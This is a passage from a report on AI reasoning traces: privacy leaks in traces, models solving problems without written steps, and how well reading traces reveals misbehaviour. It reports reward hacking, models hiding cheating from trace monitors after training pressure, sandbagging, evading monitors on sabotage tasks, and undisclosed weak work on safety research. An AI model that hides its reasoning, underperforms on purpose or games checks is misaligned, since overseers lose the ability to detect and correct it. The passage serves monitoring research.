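Businesses often give a model records about several people and instruct it to keep them confidential. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether Apertus, an open Swiss model, and five other model families follow such instructions. Each prompt contained three invented records, one of them belonging to the logged-in user, and a rule against revealing the other two. The user then asked for someone else's data, sometimes indirectly, such as by giving a wrong social security number and asking the model to correct it.

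Four of the families can reason before answering. The table shows how often the models revealed a protected record, as a percentage of replies in which the model finished reasoning. In the last column, the prompt also told the model not to repeat personal data in its reasoning.

| Model | In the answer | Only in the trace | Either | Only in the trace, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
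| Apertus 8B | 79 | 7 | 87 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 22 | 65 | 23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 27 | 50 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75 | 13 | 89 | 17 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The added instruction didn't significantly reduce these hidden leaks for any model. The only significant change was the rise for Olmo 3 7B Think.

Qwen3 8B shows how reasoning can make answers more private while exposing more data overall. Out of 100 requests with reasoning off, 55 answers reveal a protected record. With reasoning on, only 42 do. But about 23 more replies reveal the record in the trace alone (the table has 22 because of rounding), so the total is

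$$42 + 23 = 65.$$

Whether this is better or worse than 55 depends on who reads the traces. If a fraction $q$ of the leaking traces reach someone who shouldn't see them, the number of harmful leaks is $42 + 23q$. This is below 55 as long as

$$q < \frac{55 - 42}{23} \approx 0.57.$$

A hospital would therefore have fewer leaks with reasoning on if it hid nearly all traces from its patients, and more if it displayed them. With Apertus 8B, turning reasoning on raised leaks in the answer itself from 69% to 79%, so reasoning would increase leaks even if the hospital hid every trace. For Olmo 3.1 32B Think, hiding the trace would stop almost every leak in this test.

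Green and colleagues had found the same trade-off. When they lengthened the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, answers became 9.85 points more private, but the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points.

Two of Otroshi Shahreza's other results matter for choosing a remedy. With protected records in its prompt, Olmo 3 7B Think wrote them out in 32% of replies to an unrelated question about the deadline for a form. Refusals can also reveal private information. Asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning, then refused for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who did not. A filter that searches for names and numbers would not catch such a refusal.

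### Secrets that an agent works out for itself

An agent can also leak something that nobody put in its prompt. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact who recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It infers that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in a report to the employee's manager.

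Their benchmark has 1,000 such tasks, which an agent can complete without revealing the sensitive conclusion. They ran four models with reasoning on and scored each trace and answer separately:

| | Answer leaks | Answer does not leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace leaks** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **Trace does not leak** | 402 | 303 |

Turning reasoning on lowered leakage in the answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. But in another 440 cases only the trace leaked, which brings the total to 3,697 out of 4,000, or 92.4%. As in the earlier comparison, total leakage was higher with reasoning on, though this time only slightly.

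More surprisingly, only the answer leaked in 402 cases, so someone who checked only the traces would miss about one in eight leaking answers. Some of these agents may have drawn the conclusion while writing the answer. Another likely reason is that the researchers could see only summaries of the traces for Gemini, one of the four models. The summaries leaked in 67.7% of cases, compared with 82% to 90% for the other models' traces, so they may have left out some conclusions that were in the raw traces.

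Privacy instructions helped more here, at least with the answers. The best of three instructions cut leakage in the answers to 69.8% with reasoning on, but only to 86.7% with it off. This suggests that a model can use its reasoning to apply a privacy rule, even if the reasoning itself breaks the rule.

Checking an agent's actions before it takes them seems to prevent more leaks than instructing it to protect privacy. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) tested five models and found that their actions disclosed protected information in 46.8% of tasks with no safeguard and 43.0% with a privacy prompt. The rate fell to 26.5% with an audit that looked for personal identifiers, and to 17.8% with one that checked whether sharing the information suited the context. Agents under the context audit remained about as helpful. These figures cover only actions, so an agent could still have written the information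 elsewhere. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) argues that a complete privacy test would also cover traces, database queries and messages between agents, but few tests cover more than two or three of the dimensions it lists.

### Training models to reason discreetly

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that instructions substantially reduced leakage in the traces of the most capable of the five open models tested, while weaker models needed extra training. Its prompt was much more detailed than the single sentence Otroshi Shahreza added, listing the kinds of data to avoid and telling the model not even to think about them. That could explain why the two studies' results differ, but nobody seems to have tested both prompts on the same models. For now, a developer who relies on an instruction should measure its effect on the traces,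 since a clean answer is very weak evidence that the trace is clean too.

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, tried to fix what they see as the underlying problem, that models follow instructions poorly while reasoning. They trained six small models on school mathematics problems that came with instructions about the trace, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy. The training that helped most with the trace made models worse at following instructions in the answer, so the method uses one set of weight adjustments while the model writes its trace and another while it writes its answer.

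In one of their tests, a model receives a secret that it may reveal only to users who know a password. It must not repeat the password anywhere or write the secret in its reasoning trace. For Qwen3 14B, the privacy score for traces rose from 12% to 90%, and the combined score for traces and answers rose by 51.9 points. The smallest model's combined score fell from 42% to 23%.

The training also lowered all six models' mathematics scores, by 14 to 19 points. The researchers suspect that their small training set caused some of this loss, so a large developer might do better. On the privacy tests, they found no clear link between traces that leaked less and worse performance. There is still reason for caution about training this ability, because a model that can keep a password out of its trace on request might also be able to keep out evidence of misbehaviour.

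### Whether hidden traces protect know-how

Hiding traces is at most a partial defence against distillation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, showed that the output customers can still see can be enough to improve another model's reasoning considerably. The models they improved were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a competitor could match a leading model this way.

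### Matching the remedy to the leak

When the model doesn't need a piece of data, the best remedy is to keep it out of the prompt. A hospital assistant that loads only the logged-in patient's record can't copy another patient's record into its trace, whatever the user asks. This won't work for the expense report, because the assistant needs the restaurant charge and the calendar entry.

| Leak | Most suitable remedy | Main weakness |
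|---|---|---|
| Records or rules the model doesn't need | Keep them out of the prompt | Ordinary software has to decide what the model may see |
| Private data the task requires, copied into the trace | Hide the trace and restrict access to stored copies | The data can still slip into the answer |
| Names, numbers and reasoning that slip into the answer | Filter the answer | A filter that works on one model can fail on another |
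| Sensitive conclusions an agent draws | Audit its actions in context, and train it to share less | Many leaks remain |
| Unfiltered content | Hide the trace and filter any summary | These studies did not test it |
| Know-how | Hide the trace and watch for suspicious accounts | Competitors can still learn from the visible output |

Training reduced leakage by agents more than instructions did, but not by enough to rely on. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to complete tasks without revealing sensitive conclusions, and leakage in its answers fell from 78.4% to 64.8% on a new set of tasks. With the best instruction, leakage was 74.0%.

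An instruction is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort and sometimes reduces the private information in answers. But it is a poor choice as the only protection for a medical record, especially if anyone displays or stores the reasoning traces.

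## What models lose in accuracy when they write no steps

Switching reasoning off would stop leaks through the trace, but it would also remove the text in which a model does part of its work. Hiding the trace leaves that text available to the model.

Forbidding steps in the answer lowers accuracy mainly in models with no separate reasoning trace. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 14 March to 2 November and adds, "Reply with the number only." A reasoning model can count through the months in its trace and then reply "233", but a model without a trace has to produce the number immediately.

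Customers can turn reasoning off by accident. If a program changes the thinking setting while Claude is partway through using a tool, Anthropic's server turns thinking off for that request without returning an error. This can affect tool use as well as accuracy. With thinking off, Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call if the program also asks for output in a fixed format, and Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text.

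### Which tasks needed written steps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models to see where writing a chain of thought (CoT) helped. In the pooled results, writing steps raised average accuracy on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks from 45.5% to 56.9%, but on all other tasks only from 56.1% to 56.8%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

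This agrees with the theory, since recalling a fact takes few dependent steps and a long calculation takes many. The comparisons mostly concern models with no separate reasoning trace, so they measure how much accuracy such a model loses when it can't write steps in its answer. On history questions, the models lost very little accuracy.

Writing out steps can even lower a model's accuracy. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) picked six tasks on which deliberating harms people's performance, and found large drops for models on three of them. In one, the model saw strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap, but GPT-4o also did worse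 when it wrote out steps. Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks of this kind, so we can infer little from their results about how common such tasks are.

A year later, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, found that asking for steps had become less useful. Ordinary models, many of which already wrote some steps without being asked, made modest gains on average. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer. Because reasoning models write a trace even when they aren't asked for steps, the report compared some steps with more steps. Testing whether written steps matter requires removing all of them.

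*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut reasoning traces short in three Qwen3 models and both GPT-OSS models, using graduate-level science questions and a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy rose as the models kept more of their traces, so the written steps still helped these recent open models on hard questions. The size of the benefit over writing no steps is less certain, because a model interrupted partway through its reasoning may answer differently from one that had to answer immediately.

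### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

How hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning is its no-CoT capability. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions is a poor long-term measure of it, because sooner or later models answer nearly all of them. Researchers have therefore started to express it as a time horizon, in minutes of human work:

1. Collect problems and find or estimate how long each one takes a skilled person.
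2. Make the model answer each problem immediately, and check that it wrote no reasoning.
3. Correct the scores for lucky guesses.
4. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
5. Find the time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The usual curve is a logistic one. If $t$ is the time a problem takes a person, $h$ is the horizon and $s$ is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

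$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is one half. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 forum post, gives one fit for GPT-6 Astra with $h = 18.7$ minutes and $s = 0.554$. On this curve, Astra solves about 80% of problems that take a person a minute and a half, 50% of those that take 18.7 minutes, and about 26% of those that take two hours. Accuracy declines gradually, so the model still solves some problems longer than its horizon.

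The minutes in a horizon measure how hard a problem is for a person, not how long the model spends on it. Astra answers in about the time it takes to produce a few tokens. The problem may also be easier for a model than for a person, because the model may find an easier route or have seen something similar in training.

Until recently, the horizons were short and grew steadily. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on mathematics problems at 3.5 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling every nine months. On that trend, the best models would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

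The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found a much larger jump. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, with no CoT Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

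With a doubling every nine months, going from 3.5 minutes to 40 would take

$$9 \times \log_2(40/3.5) \approx 32 \text{ months}.$$

It took about nine. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used the same problems or timed them the same way. But AISI's figures for earlier models are close to Greenblatt's trend, and Astra is far above it.

### How firm the figure for Astra is

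The forum post reported a lower figure from a much broader set of tests, which shows how uncertain these numbers are. The researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and code. Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so they set it to low effort and told it to give the final answer as the first token. OpenAI's interface then reported no reasoning tokens.

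Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 sets, which left the curve with little to fit. On the 31 sets with short answers, the fit put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their final estimate was "probably around 15-40 mins".

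A commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict a score of zero on long tasks, so that assumption needs other support. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on several puzzles that take people only minutes, and would presumably fail at longer versions of them. That guess is sensible, but the estimated horizon depends heavily on how many imaginary tasks they add. With only three sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the horizon is 43 minutes, with a range of 10 minutes to about 5 hours.

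The raw scores need no such assumptions. They also show where the improvement over GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was largest:

| Task, answered with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
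| Harder abstract patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

School word problems were the showcase for chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Astra now gets 97% of similar problems right without writing any steps. In the chains of lookups, it did ten lookups in a row without an error, even though each depends on the previous answer and so should require steps.

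The gains vary by task, though. Sudoku and KenKen usually require a solver to try a number, run into a contradiction and go back, and a model can do little of that in a single forward pass. When each task is fitted separately, Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes for competition mathematics and about 15 seconds for KenKen, almost a hundredfold difference. A single figure for the whole model hides this difference, and AISI's figure of 40 minutes covers only mathematics.

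Part of the gain may also come from a change in the test. The researchers gave Astra a different instruction than earlier models because the new instruction was better at getting immediate answers. They doubt that the change matters much, and it seems unlikely to explain a jump from 1% to 55%.

### Extra tokens with nothing in them

In another experiment, the researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on after the question as filler. With 500 numbers, Astra's score rose by 12.4 points on competition mathematics, from about 77% to about 90%, and by 3.7 points on science questions. Ten numbers raised the mathematics score by only 2.1 points, and short filler lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning.

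In older experiments, filler helped only models that researchers had trained to use it, but Greenblatt has since found that merely repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improves recent models' answers.

Since filler adds no layers, the gain suggests that some competition problems split into parts that Astra can work on in parallel. The gain also means that a test with a plain prompt understates what a model can do without writing steps. The numbers were in the user's message, so Astra did this extra work without producing any tokens of its own, and a long document in the prompt might have the same effect.

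### Perplexity

In the November 2026 study of how training affects monitorability, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that no-CoT capability, a model's ability to solve problems without writing out steps, improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. The base model is the model after it has learned to predict text and before any further training.

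Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

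A plausible reason for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, though probably not the only one, is that people leave out steps when they write. For example, a geometry solution may give two angles of a triangle as 62° and 71° and continue with "so the third is 47°". To predict "47", a model has to add and subtract within a single forward pass. Training that lowers perplexity rewards a model millions of times for doing such sums internally.

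draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence for the same relation, and reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and how well the finished models do without a chain of thought. draganover concludes that improving perplexity "reliably increases" this ability, and wants every leading developer to publish the relation for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

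Models with low perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, with more layers and more mathematics in their training data. Any of these could improve unwritten reasoning by itself, so a correlation between models can't show that low perplexity is the cause. Comparing models from different developers also takes some care, because a model that splits text into longer tokens will have a higher perplexity per token on the same text.

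It may not matter much for forecasting which of these is the cause. The first and largest stage of training is meant to lower perplexity, and developers lower it with every generation of models. They could avoid a risky architecture, but they can hardly avoid making their models better at predicting text. If the relation holds, no-CoT capability will keep rising even if nobody tries to raise it.

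### What is known about Astra's architecture

Perplexity alone may not explain a jump as large as Astra's, and many people suspect its architecture contributed. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post written before the model's release, The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, and that OpenAI limits its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

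OpenAI has been much less specific. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, responded publicly that the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The post's guess that Astra goes round the loop three or four times is based on this statement, and OpenAI has not said so itself. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the matter as rumour and thinks the journalist may have meant a different technique or misunderstood this one.

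Pachocki's statement is reassuring in one way, since it rules out a model that loops hundreds of times over each token. But a factor of two may be enough to matter. The post cites an estimate, from experiments on open-weight models, that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the no-CoT time horizon. If so, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by

$$2^{\,\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx 6.2,$$

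which would take a model from 6 minutes to about 37. That is suspiciously close to the jump AISI measured. It could easily be a coincidence. The post warns that the figure of 1.3 is uncertain and that repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and OpenAI has compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not with that of the models just before it. Still, the arithmetic shows that "within a factor of two" leaves plenty of room for a large change in what a model can do without writing.

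Greenblatt worries that developers might be able to deepen a looped model after training by raising the number of loops, perhaps with a small amount of extra training. Adding depth with ordinary layers requires training a new model. Huginn, a looped model in the research literature, trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. But Huginn is small, at 3.5 billion parameters, and larger looped models have used fewer loops. A recent one with 20 billion parameters used only two. Greenblatt takes this as a sign that very deep looping may not be worthwhile at scale. The evidence is weak, because he had Claude Fable summarise the literature and hadn't read most of it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra compares with these models.

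Researchers also disagree about how much unwritten depth would be too much. The post quotes Fabien Roger, who counts a model as still relying mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses readable words. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, so his criterion would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving objects that this limit is far too high, because experts on circuits told him that a limit on depth has to be very low before it restricts much. The chains of ten lookups support Irving's view, because Astra completed them at a depth that OpenAI describes as ordinary.

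Raschka points out that looping doesn't suppress the written chain of thought. It may let a model write fewer steps, but making the model bigger would have the same effect. This fits OpenAI's finding about perplexity. If The Information's report turned out to be wrong, AISI's measurement would still be valid, because AISI tested what Astra can do, not how OpenAI built it.

### When the text becomes optional

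Suppose a model solves 95% of problems that take a person 20 minutes when it can write out its reasoning (this figure is invented). If the fitted curve is as steep as in Astra's fit, a model with a 6-minute horizon solves about 34% of these problems without writing any steps, and a model with a 40-minute horizon solves about 59%. The longer horizon therefore reduces the loss in accuracy from 61 percentage points to 36.

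Models now lose almost no accuracy on easier problems when they write no steps. A developer whose product answers short factual questions or school arithmetic could switch off reasoning in a model like Astra, if the model allowed it, and customers might never notice. Accuracy would still drop noticeably on Sudokus and on problems that take a person several hours.

The less accuracy a model loses when it writes no steps, the less reason there is to assume that its trace contains the work. He and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the text carries part of the computation only when the model could not solve the problem without it. In early 2026, an overseer who saw a model solve a 20-minute mathematics problem could be fairly confident that it had needed its written steps. With Astra, that inference is wrong more often than not. Astra probably still works through such problems in its trace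 often, as it has learned to do, but it could also have the answer before it starts to write, and a correct answer no longer helps the overseer tell which happened.

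## How well reading the reasoning reveals misbehaviour

An overseer usually wants to know whether a model is misbehaving, which is a narrower question than how it reached its answer. For example, a company that uses a coding agent wants to know whether the agent is cheating on its tests. If the agent writes, "The tests only cover the first ten rows, so I'll just return those values," a monitor can flag the cheating from that line alone, even if the trace is not fully faithful because it omits what prompted the idea and what else the agent considered.

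*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of the same gap. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the rest. A trace fails a monitor only if it omits information the monitor can't fill in, or includes it in a form the monitor can't interpret. Omitting a professor's hint is serious because nothing else in the trace may point to it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability.

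*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gave early evidence that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. GPT-4o read the reasoning traces of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, as it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught reward hacking effectively, and did far better reading the traces than reading only the actions and outputs. The weaker model's success matters because a developer has no stronger model to monitor its best one.

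### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) turned this idea into 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments. They are of three types.

| Type | What the experimenters do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing about the task, such as adding a hint | Whether that change explains the model's behaviour |
| Process | Choose a problem with few valid solutions and have experts list them | Which solution the model used |
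| Outcome-property | Choose a property of the result that they can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests | Whether the result has that property |

The score, g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two success rates, which is simply their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of bad runs flagged} \times \text{share of good runs cleared}$$

In an invented example, an agent cheats in 50 of 200 runs. A monitor that reads the traces flags 40 of the 50 cheating runs and clears 135 of the 150 honest runs, so it scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A monitor that reads only the actions clears as many honest runs but flags only 20 cheating runs, so it scores $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Flagging every run scores 0 because it clears no honest runs, and tossing a coin scores 0.25.

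Intervention tests need a correction like the one in Chen and colleagues' hint test. If a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 80%, a quarter of the runs that give the answer would have given it anyway. A monitor that doesn't attribute the answer to the hint in those runs is correct. The score therefore accounts for the fraction of runs giving the answer that did so because of the hint, which here is $(0.8 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$.

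Chance can still distort the result. OpenAI ran each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Even if the intervention has no effect, the behaviour will look more common with it in about half of all problems, and a monitor that correctly flags nothing will appear to have missed something. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues introduced a fix that uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score.

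The fix changed one worrying result from a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's original analysis had shown monitorability falling late in a large training run, but Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, leaving too little to detect. This is a good reason to be careful with any graph that shows monitorability rising or falling.

### Traces compared with actions

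OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read the reasoning.

OpenAI singles out one exception, a test of sycophancy called Scruples, where monitorability was very low. METR had expected traces to be much less informative about simple influences such as a wish to agree with the user, and this result supports that.

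Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer can therefore use a smaller model at a higher reasoning effort instead of a larger one at a low effort. This gives similar ability and a more informative trace but requires more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

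Monitoring also improved when OpenAI kept the original trace in the conversation and asked the model a follow-up question like "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors learned more when they could read the model's reasoning before its reply than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their traces. A customer who can't see the trace therefore learns less from the same question than the developer does.

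These results cover models up to GPT-5 Thinking, on tests that the models may have recognised as tests. They are strong evidence that traces were useful to overseers in 2025, but weaker evidence about later models.

### Penalising bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues trained a model with a penalty whenever a monitor detected cheating in its reasoning trace. A little of this training made the model both more capable and better behaved. With too much, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the trace while still cheating at a significant rate.

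Google has since reported a similar result. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the grader could see the model's thoughts. In relative terms, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while mentions of hacking in the traces fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

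If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there are 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the trace mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the trace does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the admissions would think that cheating had fallen by a tenth. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although the run was small and Google didn't use it for any product.

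OpenAI has a rule against this kind of training, but it disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought. Even a developer that follows the rule may still affect the traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when developers grade only the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking traces too. Also, the trace comes before the answer and influences it, so if harmless-sounding reasoning tends to lead to harmless-sounding answers, rewarding the answers reinforces that reasoning. The paper offers a remedy for each problem, and together the remedies improved both monitorability and performance compared with ordinary training.

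The evidence on training for correct results is more encouraging. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also reports gains in monitorability from rewarding answers that software can check, and links them to models settling on a narrower range of reasoning patterns. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and longer contexts in training could reduce them.

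The same study found that traces on harder tasks were consistently less monitorable. This is compatible with the theory that hard problems force a model to work in its text, because a reader may be unable to follow the text even when it carries part of the computation.

### Training for informative traces

Some researchers now want to train traces deliberately, but without a monitor that the model could learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought $C$ is informative about its own output $A$. The quantity they reward is the mutual information,

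$$I(C; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid C),$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the chain, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model refuses half of a set of borderline requests, a reader who knows nothing else faces one bit of uncertainty about each. A chain that always makes the decision clear in advance supplies the whole bit. A chain that would fit either decision supplies none.

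The method was tested on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and it improved monitorability in all three. One model had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. In models with undamaged traces, the method also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

A trace scores well under this method if it shows what the model is about to do, even if it doesn't show why. For example, the divisions that end in the teacher's 42 predict the answer perfectly. Predicting what the model will do may be enough for a monitor that has to stop a harmful action, but it probably isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether a job candidate's sex decided the outcome.

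### Whether a model can control its trace

A model might also leave things out of its trace in response to signs that someone is reading it. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace may contain. In March 2026, OpenAI measured it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined an ordinary problem with a rule about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem.

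The 13 reasoning models did very poorly at this, with the leading ones obeying the rule in only 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed it 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the rule applied to its output instead, so the rules themselves were not the difficulty. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace made them obey only slightly more often.

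OpenAI calls this low control good news, and it is good for monitoring, because a model that can't keep one word out of its trace on request will probably struggle to keep out a plan. But low control only makes deliberate concealment less likely. A model can leave out a professor's hint without trying to hide it, as the hint tests showed when control was still low. OpenAI also acknowledges that obeying a user's harmless rule is only a stand-in for what a model would do if it had its own reason to avoid detection.

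Models that struggle to control what they write in their reasoning are easier to monitor, but they are also more likely to expose private information. The models that wrote people's real ages in their traces, despite instructions to use placeholders, had much the same difficulty.

### The rise in control during 2026

Controllability has risen since the March scores. Forkast reports an increase from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, and attributes the figures to Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that controllability rose, and also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its trace.

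Leading models may never have all scored low on control of their written reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning trace better than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

It is not clear what causes controllability to change. In the March study, a small open model's controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers concluded that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise it. Perhaps the kind of training matters more than the amount, since solving equations gives a model little reward for learning to control its own reasoning.

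凤凰网 reports that AISI also found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but that they still struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. Part of the difficulty may be that even a small chance of a slip in each sentence adds up over a long trace. If a model has a 99.9% chance of keeping a forbidden subject out of each sentence, it gets through 100 sentences without a slip about 90% of the time, but through 1,000 sentences only about 37% of the time. AISI explicitly instructed the models to leave content out, so its results don't show how often models do so unprompted.

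In harsher tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is less reassuring because Astra's results without written reasoning show that the set of such tasks is growing.

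Astra's lower monitorability also makes its lower rate of flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI presents as a sign of better alignment. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80, then 40 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors still caught 80%, or that it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence for the first explanation, including tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries. But a week after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the limits of monitoring.

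### Two cases from 2026

In 2026, Astra also did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, and monitors mostly missed this.

A monitor would struggle here because even a capable model fails at some hard tasks, so a single weak attempt looks normal. A more promising check is to give the model similar tasks under different descriptions and compare many attempts, which is how researchers found GPT-3.5's preference for female nurses. That comparison doesn't depend on the model stating its reasons in the trace. The case is some evidence that monitoring individual runs is not enough, even for a developer with full access to the traces.

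The second case is a single episode from the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model wrote a thought in its trace and appeared to dismiss it, but its answer followed that thought.

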